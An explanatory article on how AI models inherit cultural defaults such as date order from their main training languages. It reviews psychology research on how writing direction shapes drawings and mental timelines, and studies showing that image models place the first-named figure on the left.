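# Detecting cultural defaults that AI models inherit from their main training languages

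## What is an inherited cultural default, and why is it hard to see?

A cultural default is what an AI model supplies when a prompt leaves open something that differs between cultures. For example, Americans read "the meeting is on 03/04/2026" as 4 March because they write the month first, while British readers take it as 3 April. If a user asks a chatbot which weekday the meeting falls on, the answer depends on which date is meant, since 4 March 2026 is a Wednesday and 3 April is a Friday. The chatbot could ask the user or give both answers. If it just answers "Wednesday", it has assumed the American convention, which the prompt didn't specify.

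The sentence about the meeting is an underspecified prompt, which means its right answer depends on a place or culture that it does not name. Here the missing information is the locale, a country or region with its own laws, units and customs. A prompt's language narrows down the possible locales but rarely identifies a single one. Britain and the United States share English, and French is an official language of 29 countries (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, *Location Not Found*, 2026).

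Researchers call such defaults "inherited" because they often follow the conventions of a dominant training language, one that makes up a large share of a model's training data (usually English). The word implies that the training language caused the default, which needs to be tested case by case. A default that looks American or English could also come from the people who tuned the model, or from a quirk of how the network processes its input.

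### The context prior

A little probability makes the idea exact. Let c stand for a cultural setting, such as "a place where people write the month first". Then

P(answer | prompt) = sum over cultures c of P(c | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, c)

The first factor, P(c | prompt), is the context prior, which is the probability a model implicitly gives to each possible cultural setting when the prompt names none. The second factor is the probability of an answer once the culture is fixed.

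Here is the date example with invented numbers. Suppose that for an English prompt the context prior puts 0.7 on month-first cultures and 0.3 on day-first ones. Suppose also that the model answers "4 March" 98% of the time when the prompt names a month-first culture, and still slips into "4 March" 5% of the time when it names a day-first one. Then

P(4 March) = 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.701

and 3 April gets the remaining 0.299. If the model draws its answers at random from this distribution, about seven users in ten will see March. But people often run models at "temperature 0", a setting that removes the randomness and returns the most probable output every time. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, chose it for exactly that reason. At temperature 0 a 70/30 split in the prior becomes a 100/0 split in the output, and every British user gets the American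 date.

Always giving the most likely answer is a reasonable policy. If 70% of users write the month first, then, ignoring small slips, always answering "4 March" is right for 70 users in a hundred. Drawing answers at random in the same 70/30 proportions would be right for only 58, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. But the two policies distribute their mistakes differently. Random drawing makes 42 mistakes, 21 in each group of users. Always giving the most likely answer makes 30, all of them for day-first users.

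Researchers can't observe a model's context prior directly, but with two cultures they can calculate it from how often the model answers "4 March" when the prompt names no culture and when it names each one. With the invented numbers, the prior is (0.701 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.70. This calculation assumes that naming a culture changes only the cultural setting, which is often untrue. The formula describes only the model's outputs, so it doesn't require the network to select a culture first and then an answer.

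### Knowing and assuming

A model can know a local fact and still not use it. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Mor-Lan and colleagues, whose LocQA test consists of questions that name no country, separate a model's capability ("can the model answer X?") from its propensity ("what does the model assume X is?"), and a cultural default is a propensity.

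To measure the gap between the two, Veselovsky and colleagues wrote two-option questions, such as whether an American or a local first name is more likely "here". They asked each question in English with the line "I live in [country]" added, then in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali without it. Models mostly did better in English with the country named, usually by more than 10 percentage points. The gap reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya-8b, a model built to be multilingual. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points for Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters to 22 points for the version with 27 billion. These models date from 2024, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date, though the phenomenon may not be.

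The comparison changes both the language and the mention of a country, so part of the gap could come from poorer recall in Bengali. Recall does get worse when the language changes. *NaijaFacts*, a test of factual knowledge in English and four Nigerian languages...

*NaijaFacts* (2026) measures how much models' scores drop when questions are asked in Nigerian languages (Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá) instead of English. In Yorùbá, scores fell by an average of 22 to 24 points on questions about Britain and the United States, but by only 9 points on questions about Nigeria, where the models knew less to begin with. Stronger models lost much less. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all their knowledge of Britain and the United States in the Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third.

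A wrong local answer can have several causes. The model may never have learned the fact, it may fail to retrieve it in that language, or it may be able to retrieve it but answer for a different place. Only the last is a cultural default. A result from Veselovsky and colleagues suggests that this default explains much of the gap they found. When they kept the question in the local language and put a single local word before it, such as the name of a dish or a currency, the gap shrank sharply. The name of a dish contains no information about local first names, for example, but it does indicate which place the question is about.

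A default also differs from an ordinary error. "5 May" is a wrong reading of 03/04/2026 for everybody, whereas "4 March" is right for some readers and wrong for others. Nor is a default the same as a stereotype, which is a generalisation about a group and typically appears when a prompt names that group. A default appears when the prompt names no group. Trying to correct a default can increase stereotyping. When Veselovsky and colleagues added the user's country to requests for short stories, the stories became more alike and, in the ratings of a judge model, more stereotyped. Finally, a model states an opinion when someone asks for its view, for example on arranged marriage, but a default can appear without such a request, as when the couple in every wedding story chose each other.

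A cultural default is not bad in itself. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* that "bias" is not automatically negative, since any use of language takes some perspective. A model that answers the date question without asking for clarification has to assume some convention.

### How models are trained, and on how much English

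Developers train a language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues text the way its training text tends to continue. If most writers in the data put the month first in dates, the model will probably read dates that way too. Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence, used for a fully open Swiss model: training on example requests and answers, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and training on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. During instruction tuning, the people and programs that write and grade the answers can shift the context prior.

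A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Many developers build one by attaching an image encoder to a language model. The encoder is a separate network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. Xu and colleagues instead convert each picture into a string of codes from a fixed list of 131,072 and treat them as additional tokens. They train their model first on uncaptioned images alongside ordinary text, then on images paired with text.

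A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures to produce an image from a written prompt. In the widely used diffusion method, developers add noise to a picture and train the network to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise. It fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, such as who stands on which side, from patterns in its training pictures.

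Filtered copies of Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages, went into at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023. English was the primary language of 40.6% of the pages in its July 2026 crawl, compared with 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) puts English speakers at 18.5% of the world's speakers. English's share of pages depends on how mixed-language pages are counted. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) classes 35.9% of sampled pages from August 2026 as English only and another 25.0% as English plus some other language. Because pages differ in length, these page shares are not shares of tokens.

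The data developers train a model on can be much more English than the web. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built under a South Korean government programme for national AI. English made up 72.7% of its first pretraining stage and 90.2% of its last. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose share of German was deliberately raised, and reached 7.2% of the main pretraining phase. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports setting aside about 40% of the training data for languages other than English, and presents this share as unusually high. It also notes that the makers of many downloadable models disclose little about their data beyond the number of tokens, so the English share is unknown for most widely used models.

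### Why such defaults go unseen

An American tester sees "Wednesday" as the correct answer to the question about the meeting. If the developers, human raters and tester all write the month first, none of them has a reason to question the answer, and a rater who marks it correct helps train the model to repeat it. Automatic judges may miss the mistake too, because they are language models that learned from much the same web text and may well have a similar context prior. A British user does notice the mistake, but sees it only once and can attribute it to carelessness. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares many answers.

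Tests can miss it as well, because they usually name the culture they ask about. A question such as "What is the drinking age in Indonesia?" acts as what Mor-Lan and colleagues call "an oracle", because it tells the model which country is meant. In the formula, naming the culture sets the context prior to 1 for that culture, so the test measures only the second factor. A model could score perfectly on such questions and still give the American answer whenever a user doesn't name a country.

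Scoring rules can also hide a default. Kaye tested how five small models handle dates, times and numbers when translating between English and German. Because English dates are ambiguous, the scoring accepted both the American and the British order. That is sensible for a study of German and English, but it means a model that always wrote the month first could score the same as one that always wrote the day first.

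A good test case therefore needs a prompt that names no culture and an answer that visibly differs between cultures. Writing direction meets both conditions. English runs from left to right, Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and the choice is arbitrary. A picture of a boy pushing a girl illustrates the sentence equally well when mirrored, so missing knowledge can't explain a model's preference for putting the boy on the left. A model with no preference should put him there in about 50 of 100 independent pictures, with a standard error of 5, so a count of 65 would be unlikely to occur by chance. The results can also be compared with human drawings, because psychologists have studied those of people who read in each direction.

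Spanish, Hindi and modern Chinese also run mostly from left to right, so a leftward habit would point to left-to-right scripts in general, not to English specifically. The imbalance between left-to-right and right-to-left text is much larger than the imbalance between English and all other languages. Arabic and Persian, two of the largest right-to-left languages, together account for about 1.4% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl.

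## Does writing direction change how people draw and think about space?

When drawing an action, people who read from left to right tend to put the person doing it on the left, and people who read from right to left tend to put that person on the right, though less consistently. Writing direction also affects how people lay out events in time and which of two pictures they name first. Some studies have found no such effects, and researchers still disagree about how much of the pattern comes from reading and how much from the brain.

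Two separate habits could explain the drawings. The spatial agency bias is the tendency to picture the agent, the one who acts, on the side where reading starts. The first-mention effect is the tendency to put whatever a sentence names first on that side. In "A boy pushes a girl", the boy is the agent and is also named first, so both habits lead an English reader to draw him on the left and an Arabic reader to draw him on the right. "A girl is pushed by a boy" separates the two habits, because the boy is still the agent but the girl is named first.

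### Drawing what a sentence describes

The research grew out of work with a man who had aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. When he looked at a picture of an action, he took the figure on the left to be the agent, even when it wasn't. As Dobel, Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues (2014) recount in *Literacy shapes thought*, healthy English speakers then showed a similar preference in their drawings, which suggested that it might be universal. But English is written from left to right, so researchers couldn't tell from English speakers alone whether the preference was universal or came from reading habits.

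Maass and Russo (2003), in *Directional Bias in the Mental Representation of Spatial Events*, asked Italian and Arabic speakers to draw simple sentences such as "The girl pushes the boy". Italians tended to put the subject on the left, and Arabic speakers tended to put it on the right. Dobel, Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues note that the preference was stronger in Italians, even compared with Arabic speakers who had only ever read from right to left. Arabic speakers who also had experience of a left-to-right script had a weaker preference. The more experience people had of one direction, the more their drawings followed it, and the relationship was almost linear. Faghihi and Vaid (2023), in their review *Reading/writing direction as a source of directional bias in spatial cognition*, give the sample sizes as 33 Italian and 79 Arabic speakers.

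In a second experiment, participants heard a sentence and decided as fast as they could whether a picture matched it. Both groups were faster when the subject of the sentence appeared on the side where their own script starts. They were also faster when the action ran from left to right. Maass and Russo concluded that reading habits and the different functions of the brain's hemispheres both play a part.

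The Arabic speakers' bias was smaller than the Italians', which suggests that script either isn't the only influence or doesn't influence both groups equally. Mendonça, Garrido and Semin (2020), in *Asymmetric practices of reading and writing shape visuospatial attention and discrimination*, note that effects are generally weaker where people write leftward, and they suspect that uneven exposure is the reason. Arabic readers see Western layouts all the time, whereas few people in the West ever see an Arabic one. Hebrew is a mixed case because its readers write text from right to left but individual letters, arithmetic and music from left to right.

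Two drawing studies found no effect of script. Altmann and colleagues (2006) gave English and Arabic speakers single verbs, such as "chase" or "is chased", and asked for stick figures. Neither group's drawings followed the direction of its script. Dobel, Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues think this was because the verbs weren't in sentences, since their own earlier experiment had found a bias only for verbs in sentences. Barrett and colleagues (2002) tested Koreans, some of whom had learned to read in vertical columns running from right to left and others in horizontal lines from left to right. Neither group consistently favored one side. Age may have hidden an effect in the column readers, who were over 60, because some spatial biases fade with age. Both explanations are reasonable, but researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

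### Brain halves or reading habits

On the hemispheric account, people favour the left whatever they read, because the right half of the brain specialises in spatial attention and handles the left side of what we see. In a standard test, people try to mark the middle of a horizontal line and usually mark it slightly too far left. Faghihi and Vaid point out that this error did not appear when researchers tested right-to-left readers. They describe a similar result from Vaid and Singh (1989), who showed people pairs of faces that smiled on one side only and asked which looked happier. Readers of Hindi and English chose the face with the smile on the left, and readers of Arabic chose the one with the smile on the right. People who read both English and Urdu, which runs from right to left, had no consistent preference. Psychologists had long treated this task as a measure of the right hemisphere's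 dominance.

Preschoolers can help test the two accounts against each other because they already have two specialised hemispheres but can't yet read. In *How Writing System and Age Influence Spatial Representations of Actions*, Dobel, Diesendruck and Bölte (2007) read sentences to German and Israeli preschoolers and adults, who then drew the scene or arranged transparent cut-outs of the characters. The adults followed the direction of their script, with Germans favouring one side and Israelis the other. The preschoolers in both countries showed no bias, which counts against an inborn preference for the left.

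Adults differ from preschoolers in much more than reading, though, and an inborn preference could develop late. Dobel, Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues therefore tested 12 speakers of Yucatec Maya and 12 speakers of Spanish, all adults in Mexico who had never learned to read. Each person heard 64 descriptions of actions and drew them or arranged toy figures. Neither group consistently put the agent on one side. The agent's position differed from chance in only one condition, in which Maya speakers drew active sentences about movement away from the agent. They put the agent on the left 63% of the time. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be luck.

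The evidence does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that the bias appears only when people learn to read and write. Each group had only twelve people, and the participants' average age was 57. If age can explain why older Koreans showed no bias, it could also explain part of this result. However, a separate study of how people name and recall pictures is consistent with that conclusion. Readers of Kannada (a left-to-right Indian script) started on the left, readers of Arabic started on the right, and people who couldn't read had no preference.

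There is also evidence that a left-to-right tendency appears before children learn to read. Grasso, Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *Embodied time*, cite an experiment in which people watched coloured circles appear one after another and then laid out cards in the same order. Even preschoolers tended to lay them out from left to right, and the tendency grew with reading skill. Those children may have picked up the direction from adults who read to them, or they may have had it already. Mendonça and colleagues treat the hemispheric and cultural accounts as complementary. Together, the accounts describe a modest pull to the left that reading can strengthen, cancel or reverse, which fits the results better than either account alone.

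Handedness matters less than writing direction. Right-handers in left-to-right cultures tend to draw faces and animals in profile facing left, and left-handers do so less or not at all. But no one has found that handedness systematically affects where people place several figures in a scene. Most people are right-handed whichever way they read, so handedness can't explain why Italian and Arabic speakers choose opposite sides.

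### The agent, or whoever comes first?

The early drawing studies mostly used active sentences, in which the agent comes first. Marklová and Delucchi Danhier (2023), in *When spatial agency bias and the advantage of the first mention are in contradiction*, used both agent-first and patient-first sentences with 300 people, 100 each for Spanish, German and Czech. Participants read each of ten sentences above an empty square and sketched the scene in it. Three sentences put the agent first ("An octopus pushes a fish"). Three put the patient first, either as a passive ("A farmer is chased by a wolf") or by moving the object to the front, which all three languages allow. The other four had no agent and patient side by side.

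Halicki, Suitner and colleagues (2020), in *What is agentic about the Spatial Agency Bias?*, described the same scenes in active and passive sentences. Italian speakers drew the scenes, and German speakers chose between two mirror-image pictures. The table shows how often the agent was on the left in both sets of experiments, excluding drawings in which neither figure was to the left of the other.

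| Participants and task | Agent named first | Patient named first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Spanish speakers, drawing | 90% | 53% |
| 100 German speakers, drawing | 82% | 50% |
| 100 Czech speakers, drawing | 76% | 44% |
| 69 Italian speakers, drawing | 86% | 59% |
| 167 German speakers, choosing a picture for a written sentence | 70% | 44% |
| 73 German speakers, choosing a picture for a spoken sentence | 72% | 31% |

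If only agency mattered, the two columns would match. If only first mention mattered, they would add up to 100%. The drawings fall in between, and a little algebra shows how the two habits share the work. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and on a logarithmic scale separate influences can simply add up. Let A be the pull of agency towards the left and M the pull of first mention. Then

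log-odds(agent on left) = A + M, when the sentence names the agent first

log-odds(agent on left) = A − M, when it names the patient first

In the Spanish, German and Czech drawings combined, the agent was on the left in 82.9% of drawings of agent-first sentences and 49.0% of drawings of patient-first ones. The log-odds are 1.58 and −0.04, which gives A = 0.77 and M = 0.81, so the two habits are about equally strong. Each habit alone would place its figure on the left a little over two-thirds of the time, and they cancel out when they conflict.

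The relative effects of agency and first mention depend on the task. For the Italian drawings, the same calculation gives A = 1.10 and M = 0.73. For German speakers who heard a sentence and chose a picture, it gives A = 0.07 and M = 0.89, so agency had almost no effect. The effect of first mention changes much less between tasks. Halicki and colleagues suggest that drawing itself favours putting the agent on the left, because the hand moves in the direction of writing. The calculation assumes that the two effects add together and that nothing else differs between the sentences. That assumption is safer for the Italian and German experiments, which used the same scenes in both forms, than for the drawings of octopuses and wolves.

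The effect of word order was no weaker when people heard the sentences. Speech has no left or right, so participants weren't just copying the layout of words on a page. Halicki and colleagues think listeners build the scene around whoever the sentence is about. To check, they asked 44 people to rate who was in control and who the sentence was mainly about, on a scale from −3 (the patient) to +3 (the agent). Switching from active to passive hardly changed the control ratings (2.40 to 2.05), but it moved the focus from the agent to the patient (1.52 to −1.46). In these sentences the first-named person is also the grammatical subject, so the experiments can't show which of the two matters.

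When 241 people saw only a verb, "kick" or "being kicked", the agent still stood on the left slightly more often for the active form (57%) than for the passive (47%). A ten-point difference is easy to miss in a small sample, which may be another reason Altmann and colleagues found no effect with single verbs.

Agency does have some effect of its own. In an experiment that Faghihi and Vaid describe, 30 Italian and 31 Arabic speakers drew teams in imaginary contests, such as men against women at chess. Over 80% of each group considered men more "agentic" than women, and young people more agentic than old people. When the description named the more agentic team first, Italian speakers drew that team on the left and Arabic speakers drew it on the right. When the description named the other team first, neither group consistently favored a side, much as with the patient-first sentences in Spanish,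 German and Czech.

The preference for drawing agents on the left may itself come from word order. In about 83% of languages the subject normally comes before the object, so a reader of English usually meets the agent to the left of the patient. Suitner, Maass and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial agency bias and word order flexibility*, predicted that the bias would be weaker in languages that let speakers change that order freely. They asked 30 native speakers of each of 14 European languages, all written from left to right, to draw an act of aggression and the giving of a birthday present. The prompts did not name the people in either scene. Participants tended to draw the agent on the left, but the tendency was weaker where word order was more flexible. Of the four drawing groups in the table, Czech speakers, whose language has very free word order, also had the lowest figures in both columns.

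Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, gives a sharper test because it is written from left to right but normally puts the object before the subject. When Malagasy speakers drew an act of aggression or giving from a prompt that named nobody, they tended to put the agent on the left. When they chose a picture for a full sentence, they preferred the agent on the right, matching its position in the sentence. Script direction and word order each have an effect, and the two agree in Italian, whose speakers show a stable bias. *Human asymmetries in AI art* later tested two text-to-image models with active and passive English sentences.

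### Objects, time and numbers

A directional habit can appear even when a scene has no agent. Someone who hears "The pen is between the candle and the stapler" can picture the candle on either side. When researchers asked 34 left-to-right readers to arrange the three objects, 24 put the candle on the left, the pen in the middle and the stapler on the right. Psychologists call such a mental picture a mental model, and it holds one arrangement even though the words allow several.

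Arabic speakers tend to build the same mental models from right to left. Spanish and Moroccan students listened to sentences such as "The table is between the lamp and the TV" and drew what they heard. The Spaniards put the lamp on the left in about 71% of their drawings, the Moroccans in about 38%. Arabic speakers who had lived in Spain for several years did so in about 59%, closer to the Spaniards than to the other Arabic speakers. The scenes involve no movement or action, so the spatial agency bias can't explain the difference.

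Writing direction also affects the order in which people name things in a picture. Dolscheid, Schlenter and Penke (2024), in *Literacy overrides effects of animacy*, showed people an animal next to an object, such as a fish and a shoe, and asked them to name both. Speakers of many languages tend to mention living things first. The 24 German adults were much more likely to do so when the animal was on the left, while the 25 Arabic-speaking adults tended to do so more when it was on the right. German children who couldn't yet read named the animal first wherever it was. The Arabic speakers differed from the Germans even though they had lived in Germany for seven years on average and used both scripts every day.

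A common test of how people think about time is to ask them to lay out pictures of a sequence in order. Tversky and colleagues (1991) did this with American and Arab schoolchildren, using pictures of breakfast, lunch and dinner. The American children put breakfast on the left and the Arab children put it on the right. *Mental Time-Lines Follow Writing Direction* (Fuhrman and Boroditsky, 2007) found that English speakers arranged events from left to right and Hebrew speakers from right to left. English speakers were also quicker to judge that one event came earlier than another when the key for "earlier" was on the left, and Hebrew speakers when it was on the right. This imagined layout of past and future is called the mental timeline. Ouellet, Santiago and colleagues (2010) found opposite timelines in Spanish and Hebrew speakers who only heard the words, so the habit doesn't depend on seeing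 text during the test.

Horizontal Chinese text changed direction in the 20th century, so researchers can compare older and younger speakers of the same language. In Hong Kong and Macau, it ran mostly from right to left before the 1950s and mostly from left to right by the 1970s. In *Generational Differences in the Orientation of Time in Cantonese Speakers*, de Sousa (2012) asked Cantonese speakers to arrange photographs of events such as a chick hatching, and tokens for moments such as yesterday and tomorrow. The two oldest, aged 73 and 69, worked from right to left almost every time, and five of the seven younger people worked only from left to right. But the study had just ten participants, three of them in the older group. One of those three never worked from right to left, and a 35-year-old worked only in that direction. The study is best treated as a promising pilot for a design that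 holds language and culture nearly constant.

People who read from left to right usually respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right, as if the numbers stood on a line. Shaki and colleagues (2009) tested this mental number line in three groups. Canadians, who read both words and digits from left to right, associated small numbers with the left. Palestinians, who read both from right to left, associated them with the right. Israelis, who read Hebrew words from right to left but digits from left to right, showed no reliable direction. This suggests that the reading directions of words and digits both affect the number line, and that conflicting habits can cancel out. Reading can't be the whole explanation, though. Faghihi and Vaid note that researchers have also reported a left-to-right link between number and space in infants and newly hatched chicks.

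It is still unclear how automatic these effects are. A meta-analysis of mental timeline experiments found a strong effect only when participants had to judge explicitly whether a word referred to the past or the future. Grasso and colleagues dispute this because they found the effect without such a judgement when people answered by moving a hand or their eyes sideways. In their own test of 83 French adults, who did judge past and future explicitly, better readers showed a stronger timeline effect. That fits the idea that reading shapes the timeline, though skilled readers may also differ from weaker ones in other ways.

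### Which pictures people prefer

Studies of which pictures people prefer give the most contradictory results. In *The Alignment of Agent-First Preferences with Visual Event Representations*, Esaulova, Dolscheid and colleagues (2021) showed 36 German speakers and 37 Arabic speakers a scene and its mirror image and asked which they liked better. The German speakers preferred the agent on the left, and the Arabic speakers preferred the agent on the right. In another experiment, 20 Italians and 20 Arabic speakers watched film clips of football goals. The Italians rated a goal as faster, stronger and more beautiful when the ball travelled from left to right, while the Arabic speakers gave the same goal higher ratings when the ball travelled from right to left.

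Treiman and Allaith (2013), in *Do reading habits influence aesthetic preferences?*, found the opposite of what the reading account predicts. They showed left-facing and right-facing pictures to Arabic-reading pupils in Bahrain, from second grade to twelfth. The pupils preferred the right-facing pictures, as American fourth-graders did. The preference was somewhat stronger in older pupils, although they had been reading Arabic for longer. These pupils judged which way a picture should face, whereas the German and Arabic speakers chose where an agent should stand relative to someone else. Reading habits might affect where people place an agent more than which way they prefer a picture to face. Still, the study was a direct attempt to repeat earlier ones, which had reported that right-to-left readers preferred left-facing pictures.

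### Reversing the direction of reading

Italians and Arabic speakers differ in much more than their scripts, so comparing them can't prove that the script is the cause. Casasanto and Bottini (2014) instead tested Dutch speakers and reversed the script for half of them. Participants read phrases such as "a year before" and "a day after" and pressed one key for the past and another for the future. Those who read normal Dutch were faster when the key for the past was on the left. The others read the instructions and phrases in mirror writing, from right to left, and after a few minutes they were faster when that key was on the right.

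This is strong evidence that reading direction can set the direction of the timeline, but it doesn't show that years of reading created the usual direction. If a few minutes of practice can reverse the habit, it may be less a fixed way of thinking than a response to what someone has just read.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Can mirror reading reverse the flow of time?*, ran a related test in Japanese, which people read both in horizontal lines from left to right and in vertical columns from top to bottom. Participants judged a sentence such as "Monday comes earlier than Thursday", in normal or mirrored writing, and then decided whether three pictures were in the right order. Among 71 people, normal vertical text sped up answers to pictures running from top to bottom, but horizontal text made no difference. A new group of 66 people then practised with mirrored text for about 20 minutes,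 which reversed their vertical timeline but not their horizontal one.

The Japanese participants had shown no horizontal timeline before the practice, so it had little to reverse. The task also differed from the Dutch one in several ways, so the result narrows the scope of the Dutch finding more than it contradicts it. People who regularly read in two directions may not form a strong habit in both.

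Researchers can also test bilinguals, which lets them change the language while keeping the kind of person the same. Park, Gagné and Spalding (2024), in *Writing direction and language activation affect how Arabic-English bilingual speakers map time*, tested students in the United Arab Emirates who rated themselves as very good or excellent in both languages. Each student read a story aloud, in Arabic or in English, and then arranged nine cards showing its scenes. Among those who arranged the cards in a horizontal order, 9 of the 32 tested in Arabic went from right to left, and none of the 28 tested in English did. The other 23 in the Arabic group went from left to right. All the students attended an English-language university, and the researchers suspect that their surroundings outweighed the language of the test.

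These students had just read a page of Arabic or English, so the direction of their eye movements could have carried over to the cards. The study of lamps and televisions avoided this problem in one test, where people who could read both kinds of script only listened to the descriptions, in one language or the other. Their drawings mostly followed the direction in which that language is written. How much practice they had with each script seemed to matter much less. Hearing a language can apparently make people think in the direction of its script, even when they see no text.

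### What a good cross-cultural design needs

No single study has combined all the useful comparisons. Each of them rules out a different explanation, and a convincing design would include as many as possible:

- Groups with opposite scripts, tested on the same scenes. Hindi and Urdu would make a good pair, because they are close relatives in speech but run in opposite directions on the page. German and Hebrew differ in grammar as well as script.

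- Bilinguals whom the researchers assign at random to one language or the other. Some should only listen, so that a change in their answers can't come from the text they have just read.

- Children who can't yet read, and adults who never learned to. The illiterate adults need a comparison group of readers of the same age from the same communities, which the Mexican study lacked.

- An experimental reversal, such as mirror writing, with the same task before and after. It works only if participants show a clear direction at the start.

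- Agent-first and patient-first sentences about the same scene, with the two characters swapping roles across participants. Otherwise a preference for drawing the boy on the left, say, could pass for a preference for agents. In picture-choice tasks, each picture should appear equally often on either side of the screen.

- A record of every script that participants read. Faghihi and Vaid criticise several studies that assumed people's reading direction without asking. Suitner and colleagues replaced two participants because they knew Arabic, and Dolscheid and colleagues excluded a German speaker who knew Hebrew.

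- Enough people and enough different scenes. By the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, one drawing from each of a little over 20 people per group would reveal a gap of 40 percentage points, such as 70% against 30%. A gap of ten percentage points would take nearly 400 people per group. Extra drawings by the same person help less, because people tend to repeat themselves.

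## Do image models share the left-to-right default?

When a prompt names two figures, text-to-image models usually put the first-named figure on the left. In *Order Is Not Layout*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in nine models and called it order-to-space bias. The bias resembles the first-mention effect in people more than the spatial agency bias, because the first-named figure tends to appear on the left even when the other figure is the one acting. But they used English prompts, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether the layout flips for Arabic or Hebrew prompts.

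### Active and passive prompts

Marklová and Delucchi Danhier followed their drawing study of Spanish, German and Czech speakers with one on image models, *Human asymmetries in AI art* (2025). They wrote ten active English sentences, such as "The cat is chasing the mouse", and a passive version of each, such as "The mouse is chased by the cat". They used Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to generate 100 images per sentence with each model, 4,000 in total. Every prompt opened with "A simple sketch of:". People then noted by hand where the agent stood. Two raters independently coded the same 800 images and agreed on 95% of them.

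| Model and sentence form | Agent on the left | Agent on the right |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, active | 676 (70.7%) | 280 (29.3%) |
| FLUX.1, passive | 260 (28.1%) | 665 (71.9%) |
| DALL-E 3, active | 518 (53.5%) | 450 (46.5%) |
| DALL-E 3, passive | 274 (29.1%) | 669 (70.9%) |

The table leaves out 208 images that showed the wrong scene or had neither figure to the left of the other.

The passive sentences are more informative because in the active ones the agent is also named first. People who drew patient-first sentences put the agent on the left about half the time. Both models put the agent on the right in more than 70% of the passive images, so the first-named patient went on the left.

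The log-odds calculation used for the human drawings can also be applied to the image models. In the Spanish, German and Czech drawings, agency (A) and first mention (M) had about equal leftward effects, at 0.77 and 0.81. For FLUX.1, M is 0.91 and A is −0.03, so agency had no visible effect. For DALL-E 3, M is 0.52 and A is −0.38, so agents tended somewhat towards the right. The study is inconsistent about which model is more sensitive to sentence form, but its counts show that FLUX.1 is. The share of agents on the left fell by 43 percentage points from active to passive for FLUX.1, and by 24 for DALL-E 3.

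M is the more reliable of the two estimates. The same characters appear in both versions of a sentence, so a tendency to draw cats on the left, for example, would not affect it. That kind of tendency could affect A, because the characters never swap roles. The doctor always examines the patient, and the teacher always scolds the pupil. If DALL-E 3 tends to draw teachers on the right for some other reason, that would look like a tendency to draw agents on the right.

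The results for passive sentences fit Marklová and Delucchi Danhier's suggestion that the models may be amplifying a Western bias. For active sentences, however, the models' bias was weaker than that of the people who drew, who put the agent on the left 83% of the time. The comparison also depends on people's task. German speakers who heard a sentence and chose between two pictures picked the one with the agent on the left for 72% of agent-first sentences and 31% of patient-first ones, almost exactly FLUX.1's pattern. The people who chose pictures may be the fairer comparison, because an image model has no writing hand to pull the agent to the left.

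### Two figures and no agent

Zhang and colleagues avoided having one figure act on another in most of their prompts. Their test, OTS-Bench, has 4,300 cases built from 138 people, animals and objects and 172 actions and states. In 1,700 of the cases, a model draws two figures from a prompt that doesn't specify their positions, such as "One chicken is stretching its neck tall and one parrot is looking upward". The chicken and the parrot are doing separate things, so apart from what they are, the only difference that could affect the layout is which is mentioned first. The same kinds of figures appear in the opposite order in other prompts.

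A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged which figure was on the left and discarded unclear images. Each image model then received a score,

Hom = |2p − 100|

where p is the percentage of usable images with the first-named figure on the left. An even split scores 0, and a model that always chooses the same side scores 100. The version of FLUX.1 that both studies tested, FLUX.1-dev, scored 88.8. If 2p − 100 = 88.8, then 2p = 188.8 and p = 94.4, so it put the first-named figure on the left in about 94 of every 100 images.

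The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign, so the score doesn't show direction. A model that put the first-named figure on the *right* 94.4% of the time would also score 88.8. This doesn't matter for English prompts, where the layouts clearly follow word order, but anyone comparing English with Arabic would need to keep the sign. The score also pools all the prompts, so a model could score 0 even if it always drew cats to the left of dogs, whichever the prompt named first.

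The table converts each score back into a percentage. Its last two columns come from another 400 pairs of things that have a correct arrangement.

| Model | Score | First-named figure on the left | Accuracy when word order matches the correct layout | Accuracy when word order contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 52.6 | 76.3% | 83.3% | 23.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 84.2 | 92.1% | 84.8% | 21.1% |
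| FLUX.1-dev | 88.8 | 94.4% | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 91.6 | 95.8% | 81.8% | 28.2% |
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4 | 85.2% | 87.7% | 18.2% |
| Midjourney v7 | 86.8 | 93.4% | 90.2% | 21.7% |
| Kling v2 | 77.2 | 88.6% | 93.6% | 14.1% |
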